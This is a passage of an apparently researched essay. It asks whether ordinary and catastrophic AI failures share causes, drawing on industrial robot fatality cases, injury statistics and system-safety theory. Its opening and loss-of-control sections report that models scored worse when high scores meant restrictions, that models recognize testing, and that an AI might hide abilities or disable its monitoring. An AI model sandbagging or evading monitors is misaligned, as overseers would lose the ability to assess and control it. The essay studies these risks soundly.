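A more useful reply is to break the catastrophe into steps and test each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to experiments on whether AI systems can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software built around them. So far the results concern separate abilities, and none shows that a current system could cause a full loss of control. Such tests can provide evidence for or against the danger. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, in which a developer uses test results to argue that a system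 couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument worked for the models of 2025 but might soon stop working.

Capability tests are informative only if the system does its best. In some experiments described by Bengio and colleagues, models scored lower after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognize when they are being tested. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, goes further and suggests that an AI system might not try to escape until it knew that it could. If all good behavior were explained this way, it could never count as evidence of safety, and the original objection would apply again.

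Control evaluations avoid part of the problem because their results don't depend on the model's own aims. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, trains or instructs a model to attempt something harmful and checks whether the monitoring and access limits stop it. The results still depend on the red team getting the model to use its full abilities.

Such tests would answer the objection better if people agreed beforehand on what the results would mean. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to decide how capable a model must be before precautions should become mandatory, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that early warning signs may be difficult to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would prove them wrong. People who put catastrophe first could do the same, for instance by agreeing to lower their estimate of the risk if red teams repeatedly failed to get much more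 capable models past the safeguards.

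## The case that both kinds of failure have the same causes

A red team tests whether safeguards work on the day of the test. People who take the third view, that small and large accidents have the same causes, worry more about whether the safeguards will still work later, when staff grant exceptions or work falls behind schedule. They draw on system safety, an engineering approach that attributes accidents to poor control of the whole system rather than to the failure of one part or person.

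Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply that approach to AI. They compare AI development with disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion. They want developers to manage social and organizational processes as well as technology, to prevent "both everyday misbehavior and large-scale crises".

The argument for shared causes combines the claim that accidents come mainly from how people arrange and run a system with the claim that the same arrangements lead to both small accidents and catastrophes. Robot accidents can test only the first claim, because none of them grew into a catastrophe.

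### The safety pole

The death at a Michigan die-casting plant in July 1984 is good evidence that arrangements matter. The victim was 34, had been a die-cast operator for 15 years and had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course three weeks earlier. The plant had added the robot to an existing production line, according to NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). About once a minute, the robot took a casting out of a machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it in a press for trimming.

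A safety rail with an interlocked gate closed off part of the cell. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap between the rail and the trim press. Anyone could walk in through the wider gap without opening the gate, and the robot would keep running. A "safety pole", a steel post four inches thick, stood inside the cell and was meant to block the arm if it moved erratically.

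At about 1 p.m. on July 21 the operator went in, either through a gap or past the rail. He had an air hose, so he may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor, although the CDC noted that another employee usually did that job with the robot on hold. As the robot turned, its rear end pinned him against the pole. It stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A co-worker at the next machine couldn't see him and heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The first teach pendant that rescuers tried didn't free him, so they fetched another from a second robot. He died five days later.

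NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim". His course had taught him to stay out of a running cell, and colleagues had warned him after seeing him inside one. But his managers hadn't recognized the danger of the pole either, so they couldn't have warned him about it. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), the investigators' fuller account, advised against using such poles at all.

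Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot moved erratically that day. A safeguard against the failure people feared had created a fatal hazard in normal operation. Safeguards therefore need testing for the dangers they add as well as the ones they address. It can still be right to guard against rare failures, because other designs might have dealt with erratic motion without trapping anyone. Sanderson and colleagues mention a US manufacturer whose robots reversed when they met an unexpected obstruction.

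Calling the death human error also draws attention away from other people's decisions, such as leaving a gap wide enough to walk through and choosing where to put the pole. The investigators noticed both, and most of their design advice was about barriers and pinch points, but they still ranked the operator's behavior first. OSHA now lists only inadequate guarding and a badly placed pole as possible causes of what is evidently the same accident.

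After the death, the plant covered the gaps with a chain-link fence. NIOSH's first report said this made unauthorized entry "impossible". Sanderson and colleagues changed that to "more difficult" and pointed out that employees sometimes climb fences.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a theory that covers accidents of this kind. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told the trade magazine Control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. It acts on a process, receives feedback and has to keep the process within safety constraints, such as a rule that a robot arm must not move while someone is within reach. In STAMP, an accident happens when no controller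 enforces a necessary constraint.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Many accidents happen because the model doesn't match how the process actually behaves.

Engineers use a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for such problems before anyone gets hurt. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. They then diagram who or what controls each process, search the diagram for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. Thomas (2019) lists four types of unsafe control action in teaching slides for the method.

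The entries below apply the method to the accident at the light-beam reflector, where a worker's cleaning restarted a waiting robot. They are illustrations, not findings about the case, because OSHA's description is only a few lines long.

| Type of unsafe control action | In the reflector case | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Nobody locked out the robot before the cleaning | Lockout |
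| An action creates a hazard | The controller started the arm with a worker in reach | A device that detects people and blocks motion |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The restart came before the worker had left | A restart button outside the cell |
| An action ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot's pause ended when the sensor gave its signal | A stop that lasts until someone resets it |

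One accident can fit several types because the types are prompts for finding hazards. An analyst would then write out each unsafe action in full. *From Silos to Systems*, a 2024 paper on using STPA for AI, divides the description into five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the circumstances and the hazard. Here, the robot's controller (1) gives (2) a command to resume (3) while a worker is within reach (4), so the arm may strike a person (5).

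Both the controller and the worker probably had a wrong model of the situation. The program moved the robot when it received the sensor's signal and had no information about the worker, who may have assumed that a stationary robot would stay stationary. The accident also happened because someone had cleaned the reflector, which restored it to good working order. This is a clear example of Dobbe's first lesson from Leveson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

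STAMP is more useful for finding remedies than for proving what caused an accident. An analyst with hindsight can nearly always find a constraint that nobody enforced, and two analysts may draw the same system differently.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he studied systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and are so tightly coupled that one problem leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because the possibility is built in, even if they are rare. He wrote that the system, "not the operators", had caused the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

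Perrow and Leveson agree that blaming operators explains little, but they disagree about what engineers can do. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that compares them, Perrow doubted that the nuclear industry could run its plants safely, while Leveson is more confident. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize both Perrow's theory and a rival school, which studied organizations with unusually good safety records. They think the debate between the two relied on narrow definitions and confused reliability with safety.

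Leveson's optimism suits a robot cell, which is simpler than a nuclear plant and which a worker can make safe by cutting the power and releasing any stored energy. It is harder to say whether Leveson or Perrow is right about advanced AI. If Perrow's account fits, better management won't be enough for the most dangerous systems, and the safest course may be not to build them. That would be closer to the case for putting catastrophe first than to the view that developers can deal with both kinds of failure by fixing the same faults.

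### The death of Wanda Holbrook

A more complicated robot accident in July 2015 killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant where robots welded trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Her husband sued several companies. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes what both sides thought had most likely happened.

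Prodomax, the integrator, had divided the line into six zones separated by movable walls. Anyone who needed to enter a zone pressed a button at its door. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, while the other zones kept running. The worker then had to put a lock on the open door so that it couldn't close.

That day the robot in zone 150 had reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a hitch. The hitch was crooked, the robot couldn't pull it out, and its arm stopped across the wall. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in, but the arm kept that wall from rising. To guide the robot free, she needed to be in zone 140. The rules required her to go back out and request entry at the door of zone 140, but she climbed over the wall, which stood 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform. Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall between it and zone 130 was still down.

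The sensors in zone 140 could register a fixture as empty if its hitch moved by only four millimeters. This seems to have happened after Holbrook moved the stuck arm. A robot from zone 130 reached in to place another hitch and crushed her head.

Within hours the line had a new program that shut down the whole line when any door opened. Holbrook had entered through the door of zone 150 before she climbed the wall, so this program would probably have saved her. Someone who agreed with Perrow could point to the combination of a crooked part, a blocked wall and an oversensitive sensor, while someone who agreed with Leveson could point to how quickly a change in the program dealt with the danger.

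Prodomax argued that it couldn't have foreseen such a dangerous act. The court disagreed, because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people from crossing between zones as Holbrook did. But the court didn't rule that the line was defective, and said it might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

### Who gets the blame

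People explained Holbrook's death very differently. Regulators found that the plant wasn't using lockout when she entered the cell and fined it $7,000, according to the trade publication Food Manufacturing. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reported that her husband's complaint described a malfunctioning robot, and an IBTimes UK headline called it a "rogue robot". According to the court's opinion, a sensor gave a false reading, but the robot that killed her was carrying out its program.

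Describing a robot as autonomous can lead people to blame it more for an accident. In a 2019 experiment reported by ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan showed people descriptions of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. Participants blamed the robot almost as much as the human when it was described as autonomous, but almost as little as environmental factors when it was described as non-autonomous. Reading a short description is very different from investigating a death, and the experiment doesn't show who deserved the blame. But it is a reason for caution when assigning blame for AI incidents, since developers and journalists often call AI systems autonomous.

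The researcher Madeleine Elish has described the opposite problem, in which an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator shields the system's reputation and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The die-cast operator fits this only partly, because he could have stayed out of the cell.

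Citing Elish's work, Dobbe warns that rules requiring human oversight of AI can leave front-line staff answerable for failures they couldn't prevent. Dobbe also discusses Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. Tesla emphasized that drivers must stay engaged. Federal investigators found that Brown and the truck driver had both made errors, but also that the car's design let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and that its automated control system couldn't identify a crossing truck.

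The number of accidents that surveys attribute to "human error" depends partly on how far investigators looked for causes beyond the person nearest the machine.

### Applying system safety to AI

Dobbe uses Leveson's ideas to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent people, but those it still accused would have needed a good way to challenge the decision.

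In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA and two related methods to a much larger danger, loss of control over AI. They model a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. Because they worked from public documents and did not study a particular company, they identified possible hazards rather than actual faults.

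In one of their scenarios, the overseers shut the agent down too late. They may make the right decision, but a slow approval process or a delayed alert gives the agent time to do harm first. This can happen without any component breaking, as it did at the reflector.

Another hazard develops over months as staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more and more code. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressure to get work done, so several safeguards weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues also found that published safety frameworks gave a named party authority to expand an agent's deployment but didn't specify who could cut it back.

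These scenarios are the best argument for treating ordinary and catastrophic failures together. The same outdated permissions could let an agent delete a database by mistake or let a more capable one disable its own monitoring. A company that kept its permissions up to date would reduce both risks without deciding which mattered more.

The historical evidence that disasters and everyday failures have the same causes is weaker. Kroll and colleagues trace past disasters to conditions such as constant rush, poor communication and weak internal controls, which they say are widespread in the technology industry. But if these conditions are that common, most organizations that have them must avoid disaster. A study of disasters alone can't show how much the conditions raise the risk, because it leaves out similar organizations that had no disaster.

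Supporters of system safety also differ in how much attention they give catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat AI itself, or technology nobody has built yet, as the source of disaster, and they object most when talk of such dangers distracts from how real systems cause harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by contrast, argues that safety research covers both social harms, such as bias, and catastrophic ones, and that the people working on each should cooperate more. But it opposes defining the field as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on alignment and proposals such as licensing powerful models.

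### Deciding what counts as unsafe

System safety requires someone to specify what a system must not do. For a robot cell, a ban on automatic movement while anyone is within reach covers most of the danger. AI is often useful for tasks where such rules are hard to write. *Safe AI* (2022) gives the example of translation, which nobody can specify concisely. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules identified by the research can be, but a general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm.

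Specialists haven't settled what to count as a hazard either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any AI system, or only in a superintelligent one that is scheming. The answer determines whether an ordinary company has to look for the problem.

One reply is that a safety constraint doesn't have to list every harmful act. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a company's safeguards must always match what its model can do. If they fall short, the company must strengthen them or restrict the model. A company could follow this rule without predicting everything that might go wrong, but it would have to know the model's abilities. A model could hide those by deliberately doing badly on tests.

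Deception, unlike dirt on a reflector, is deliberate, and that is a problem for the methods themselves. One of the three methods that Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trying to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's model to classify the ways people can lose control of AI, but they leave alignment out of their framework. They call it an open question whether the framework could apply to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, the systems that most worry people who prioritize preventing catastrophe.

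## How often early robots moved on their own

Robots from about 1976 to 1990 broke down often and sometimes moved without a command. People on all sides of this debate tend to accept that robots hurt workers because of how factories installed, guarded and used them, and these years are the hardest test of that belief.

Much of the evidence comes from Japan, which had far more robots than any other country. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a study from the Labor Ministry's safety institute, attributed about half of the danger to faults in the robots themselves, a larger share than for other automatic machines. This counts against the view that robots have hurt people mainly through integration failures. Even a mundane fault like a leaking valve is a failure of the robot itself, not of how someone installed or used it.

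### Eighteen near misses

Official accident reports had no category for robots, so the researchers had few injuries to study. They based their estimate largely on 18 near misses that companies described in a questionnaire.

| Recorded cause | Near misses |
|---|---|
| Robot malfunctioned in normal operation | 1 |
| Other equipment malfunctioned in normal operation | 1 |
| Someone carelessly approached the robot | 2 |
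| Robot malfunctioned during teaching or testing | 3 |
| Other equipment malfunctioned during teaching or testing | 3 |
| Malfunction in manual operation | 3 |
| Malfunction during inspection, adjustment or repair | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

Only two of the 18 cases happened because someone approached the robot carelessly, while 14 involved some kind of malfunction. Twelve happened during teaching, testing, manual operation or repair, when people often have to be close to the arm.

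But the list doesn't clearly support the estimate of "about half". The robot is listed as the faulty machine in four cases, and the source of six other malfunctions isn't given, so the robot could account for four to ten of the 18 events. Kawaguchi and colleagues attributed the other half to people. That half must include some events listed as malfunctions, because only four of the 18 are listed as something else. In some of those malfunctions, an operator may have pressed the wrong button.

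English-language authors then described the same 18 events in different ways, so readers could take them as evidence against the machines or against the workers, depending on the version they read. Jones's 1986 PhD thesis at Imperial College London, *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, takes the figures from a 1977 article by Sugimoto, so the events were at least five years old by the time of the 1982 study. The thesis calls them "accidents" and counts the three malfunctions during inspection, adjustment or repair as human errors. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) calls them near accidents. Sanderson and colleagues, who blamed the 1984 Michigan death mainly on the operator's behavior, say that all 18 caused injuries and that unauthorized entry was an important factor.

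### Machines that failed every few days

There is better evidence that the robots were unreliable. In September 1981 the trade magazine Nikkei Mechanical surveyed robots' mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. It was under 100 hours for 28.7% of robots and under 1,000 hours for 75.1%. A robot that averaged 100 hours and ran 16 hours a day would fail about once a week. Some manufacturers said reliability had improved greatly, but Kawaguchi and colleagues replied that even the improved figure was 2,500 hours at most, and that it fell once a customer connected the robot to other machines. Jones points out that the published figures omit the sample size.

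Most of these failures probably didn't make an arm move. Control system faults were the most common problem in the survey, at 66.9%, followed by trouble with the jigs and tools, at 45.5%. "Runaway", meaning erratic motion from electrical noise or a similar cause that nobody could reproduce, was reported at 11.1%. The percentages add up to 204%, evidently because respondents could name several problems, so runaway made up only about one in 18 of the problems named. The Japanese researchers still thought 11.1% was far from small, but the survey doesn't show how often runaway hurt anyone.

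They also describe such motion at one car plant. During a training session, an arm suddenly swung in an unintended direction. Another robot extended its arm and turned as soon as someone switched it on, and stopped only when it hit a welding machine. A third robot's arm jerked upward during ordinary work. The plant had a dozen or more such incidents a year and traced them mainly to faulty valves, position sensors and circuit boards, but also to staff mistakes. In one case, someone had selected the wrong car model and the robot damaged the part it was welding.

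One arm at the plant shot upward when a worker shut off the hydraulic pressure at the end of a job, so even turning a machine off could be dangerous.

Sweden had similar incidents. Safety officials visiting one site learned that a failed valve had sent an arm at speed to the end of its range and that a worn cable had caused another arm to drop. Neither incident injured anyone.

Faults could also lead to accidents indirectly, because each breakdown gave someone a reason to go near the robot. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe workers making up for machines that weren't yet very capable. Advanced robots had dozens of sensors and stopped when they detected a problem, but manufacturers disagreed about whether a stop should cut the power or hold the arm still with the power on. A repairer could walk up to a robot that had stopped because of a fault but could still move. If it then struck the repairer,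 both the fault and the way the factory handled it would have contributed.

### The first Japanese deaths

The early deaths look more ordinary than the near misses. Sanderson and colleagues summarize four from Japan. In one, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. In another, a man climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part and the robot crushed him. A third man restarted a robot before he was completely out of its way. The fourth died when a colleague started a welding robot without realizing he was still inside the cell.

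The first description fits Kenji Urada, a Kawasaki worker. Hallevy writes that the robot deliberately pushed Urada aside as a threat, but a simpler explanation is that he climbed into the path of a running machine. But the first and third descriptions may refer to the same death, because Urada died in 1981 and a Labor Ministry survey lists an accident that year that closely matches the third.

Kawaguchi and colleagues give more detail on what appear to be the last three of these deaths. The welding victim had gone in to explain the robot to two colleagues. The man on the conveyor was lifting the defective part with both hands when a limit switch, which detects when something reaches a set position, apparently started the arm. The third man had disconnected the robot from a gear-finishing machine while he adjusted it. When he reconnected them, the arm behind him extended. In all three cases,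 a stationary robot started as part of its normal operation when the victim wasn't expecting it.

The Labor Ministry's survey, published in 1983 and reproduced by Jones, covered 190 plants with more than 4,300 robots. It found 11 accidents in four and a half years, all at six plants. In four of the 11, the robot went wrong or moved erratically. One of these robots threw a welding worker against a machine, and the worker missed seven days of work. The other three struck people during inspection, teaching and repair, none of whom missed any work. The two people killed in the survey's accidents were the man on the conveyor and the man at the gear-finishing machine.

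Erratic motion did injure people, but the deaths described in detail came from restarts or from people entering a running cell. This may be because people teaching or repairing a robot are usually watching it, while both men who died in the surveyed accidents were hit from behind. Eleven accidents are too few to establish this explanation.

### Six deaths from "unexpected movements"

According to *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a May 1987 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, a Labor Ministry official said that robots had killed ten people in Japan in nine years. Six had died after unexpected movements, "such as turning left instead of right". One worker was repairing a robot arm when it shot upward and struck him.

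According to the story, the robots "malfunctioned or were operated incorrectly", so it is unclear whether the six movements were erratic. A robot can turn the wrong way because of a control fault or because a programmer mixed up left and right. An arm that shoots upward during repair may have a broken valve, or someone may have failed to release the pressure in it.

In an experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, Sugimoto and colleagues deliberately made a robot arm move in the wrong direction. Eleven people pressed the button to raise the arm, but it moved toward them, as it would have if they had pressed "advance". They took about half a second on average to let go of the button. To them, a faulty circuit would have looked the same as pressing the wrong button, and investigators of a fatal accident could have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

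Britain's Health and Safety Executive used a stricter term, "aberrant" behavior, which covered only movement caused by a control-system malfunction. It told factories to consider such behavior separately from a robot's designed behavior. The restarts at the conveyor and the gear-finishing machine don't meet that definition. Erratic motion may have caused few or none of the six deaths if the Japanese official included restarts in that count, but it could have caused all six if the official left them out.

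### Robots and power presses

None of this shows whether robots were especially dangerous, which depends on how many were in use. The earliest rate comes from a survey of 21 branches of the Swedish Metalworkers' Union. Its members worked with about 270 robots, which injured 15 people in the 30 months from January 1976 to June 1978:

15 injuries ÷ (270 robots × 2.5 years) = 1 injury a year for every 45 robots

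The Swedes concluded that accidents were rare. Kawaguchi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite by comparing robots with power presses, the most dangerous machines in Japanese industry, which injured one person a year for every 50 machines. Kawaguchi's group warned, however, that conditions in Sweden and Japan differed.

The two rates are close. At the rate for Japanese presses, the Swedish robots would have injured 13.5 people instead of 15. Even if accidents happen at random, 15 injuries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 27 robots to one per 80. The calculation also assumes that all 270 robots were running from the start. It is therefore fair to conclude that robots were roughly as dangerous per machine as presses. That is still a poor result for robots, because operators fed many presses by hand, whereas robots were supposed to work with nobody nearby.

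A later Swedish study found only one accident a year per 100 robots, but its researchers said they had missed many cases. The definition of a robot was also unclear. Another Swedish series covered 36 accidents from 1979 to 1983. Helander and Karwan caution that 28 of them involved "manual manipulators", used mainly to move material, so the series may reveal little about robots. Kawaguchi and colleagues put the number of robots in Japan in 1982 at more than 90,000, while an international comparison in Jones lists 13,000. Dividing the same number of accidents by those two totals gives rates that differ by a factor of seven.

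### Two answers from the ILO

In May 1985, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, blamed most robot mishaps on human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. It said workers could avoid them by being more aware of the risks, but it also wanted designers to build in protection, including a signal that would sound if a robot started up by itself near workers.

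The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011) cites Japanese investigations that found nearly the reverse, attributing more than 50% of robot accidents to faults in the control system's electronic circuits and less than 20% to human error. These statistics may date from the 1998 edition. The article concludes that careful behavior can't prevent accidents caused by system faults, so designers and operators have to provide technical protection.

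The Japanese investigations probably include 350 incidents that Sugimoto reported in 1985. According to Jones, Sugimoto attributed 81.6% of them to mechanical or electrical problems and 18.4% to operator error, the latter consistent with the encyclopaedia's "less than 20%". Operators accounted for a larger share of unexpected movements (38.1%), with the other 61.9% due to robots and associated equipment.

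A 1987 study by Jiang and Gainer supports the 1985 statement. It covered 32 accidents in the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Japan, and *A Risk Assessment of Human-Robot Interface Operations*, a master's thesis by Alvarado (2002), summarizes the results. Jiang and Gainer could determine a specific cause in only 24 cases, and human error was the primary cause in 13 of those (54%). Yet they named poor or missing safeguarding as the major cause overall, reasoning that adequate guards would have kept workers out of the robot's reach during normal operation.

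### Why the figures disagree

Small samples explain only part of the conflict. If Jiang and Gainer's 24 accidents were a random sample, the true share of human error could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Even the low end is well above Sugimoto's 18.4%, so the two studies must have been counting different things.

One difference is that Sugimoto's 350 cases were incidents, a broader category than injuries. People are likely to remember an arm that leaps up for no reason, even if it misses everyone, and less likely to report the many times someone leaned into a cell and came out unharmed. Researchers who observed eight Swedish workplaces over 14 days recorded 24 critical situations, according to Jones. The robot came close to a person or touched one in 18 of them, and Jones mentions only one situation in which a system went out of control, after a cable broke. Near misses that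 companies report from memory may therefore exaggerate the share of erratic motion.

Definitions probably matter even more. The man on the conveyor was standing where a barrier could have kept him out, and he died after a limit switch started an arm that still had power. Different investigators could reasonably call that operator error, an equipment problem or bad safeguarding. Jiang and Gainer often assigned several causes to one accident. Sugimoto's division into equipment and operators, at least as Jones reports it, had no separate category for a missing fence.

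Early robots hurt people through malfunctions as well as integration failures. In the Labor Ministry's survey, erratic motion or another malfunction played a part in four of 11 accidents. Integration failures may still have been the main cause. That would fit the deaths described in detail, but the evidence doesn't establish it for injuries in general. The early proportions also may not apply to later robots, which became more reliable.

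## What injury databases show since 1992

Records from the 1990s onward cover many more accidents than the early Japanese and Swedish surveys, and the robots involved were more reliable. The records show fairly clearly what people were doing when a robot hurt them, but rarely show why the robot moved.

### The 41 US deaths

Layne's keyword search of the national fatality census found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. The count includes deaths in which a robot knocked someone into another machine or someone fell while repairing a robot, but excludes those where the description mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job.

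Of the 41 deaths, 34 (83%) involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the victim. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each, which Layne attributes largely to their car industries.

At least 24 people (59%) died during robot maintenance. The descriptions include the task for 17 of them, and 12 of those were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs can seem too short to justify a full lockout, especially when they are holding up a production line.

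The true share of deaths during maintenance is probably higher than 59%, because Layne could count only what the descriptions mentioned. Maintenance appears in eight of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 (42%) and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017 (73%). The increase may reflect more detailed descriptions rather than more dangerous repairs. The share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%, and the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so the later figure is the better guide to the true share.

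The census's standard codes are less informative than its descriptions. Eleven of the 41 deaths have the code for being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. A researcher who relied on that code alone would miss more than half of the maintenance deaths.

### Injuries that workers survived

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched OSHA's severe injury reports and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

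Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a sensor that reliably detects a whole person may miss a finger. They also want employers to write more structured and detailed accounts. Mobile robots make up 30% of these accidents but only 17% of the deaths Layne counted. The numbers are so small that the difference could be chance.

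The largest US collection of robot injuries comes from Ohio, where the state insures about two thirds of workers. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 2,399 claims in a keyword search. Three reviewers rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not", discussed the uncertain cases and kept 1,076.

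Most of these injuries were minor. In 917 claims (85%), the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. A few serious injuries account for most of the cost. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Many claims had little to do with a robot's movement, including the 21% that involved overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and the 11% that involved falls, slips or trips. In at least 202 claims (19%), the robot had no power.

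Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and those for injuries that kept someone off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. In manufacturing, they fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. The pandemic closed many factories in 2020, so that comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Large employers can also insure themselves, and if more of them began doing so, the database would show fewer claims even if work had become no safer. Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards helped, but they had no reliable employee counts to calculate rates.

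Temporary workers complicate the trend too. Temp agency employees made 114 of the claims, and 98 of them were working in manufacturing. The database lists them under services because the agency is their employer, so a factory that replaced its own staff with temps could appear safer than it was. But this can't explain much of the decline in manufacturing claims, since annual claims in services rose only from six to eight. Suresh and colleagues are more concerned that temporary workers may not know the workplace well or get enough safety training.

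### What "collaborative" means in Ohio

Suresh and colleagues classed 815 claims (76%) as involving collaboration with a robot and only 34 as involving an autonomous or automatic one. These counts could make collaborative robots, which are designed to work close to people, seem especially dangerous.

That is unlikely, because more than half of the study period had passed before either the US guidelines for collaborative arms (2012) or an international specification (2016) existed. Claims were also more frequent in the early years.

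The label seems to describe the job rather than the robot's design. The reviewers applied it to work like assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. Someone who loaded parts for a conventional welding robot could qualify, and welders and related workers made more claims than any other occupation. In 590 claims (55%), the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. The 76% figure is reasonable evidence that people worked closely with robots, but not that a newer kind of robot injured them.

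### Deaths in Japan and accidents in Korea

Japanese deaths follow the American pattern even more strongly. In *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015) use labor ministry data to list 23 people killed by industrial robots between 2000 and 2009. Eighteen died while troubleshooting a machine that still had power, three during maintenance and two during normal operation.

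Hoshi and Sugimoto blame production lines designed as though nobody will need to go inside. A part slips slightly out of place, the robot's hand catches on it and stops, and a worker has to go in to straighten it. The worker may have to squeeze through the line or cross the robot's path, out of sight of whoever is at the control panel. Japanese rules require employers to take measures such as stopping a machine before anyone adjusts or cleans it, but workplaces don't always comply.

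They also describe a form of lockout in which each person locks the start switch before going inside. It hadn't become common in Japan, probably because one person who was slow to come out could hold up the whole line. An earlier analysis by Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (2012), likewise found that accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

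The Korean figures are probably closer to Layne's than they first appear. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 using official statistics and investigation reports. They classified 46% as operation, 43% as maintenance and 11% as installation or preparation. But typical "operation" accidents involved someone checking products, dealing with an emergency or removing debris without properly stopping the robot. Layne would probably have counted some of these as maintenance.

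The robot crushed or trapped someone in 191 of the Korean accidents (52%) and collided with someone in another 134 (36%). Lee and colleagues attribute 237 accidents (64%) directly to unsafe behavior and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest group under unsafe behavior is the 148 cases in which people entered or reached into a dangerous place.

Like the early arguments over human error, the method attributes each accident to either unsafe behavior or unsafe conditions, even if the conditions made the behavior possible. Lee and colleagues suspect that haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines lead to much of the unsafe behavior. They recommend that companies consider these pressures in their risk assessments, which usually cover only physical hazards.

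The study also contains a dating error. It gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, although its data begin in 2009.

### The same accidents, classified again

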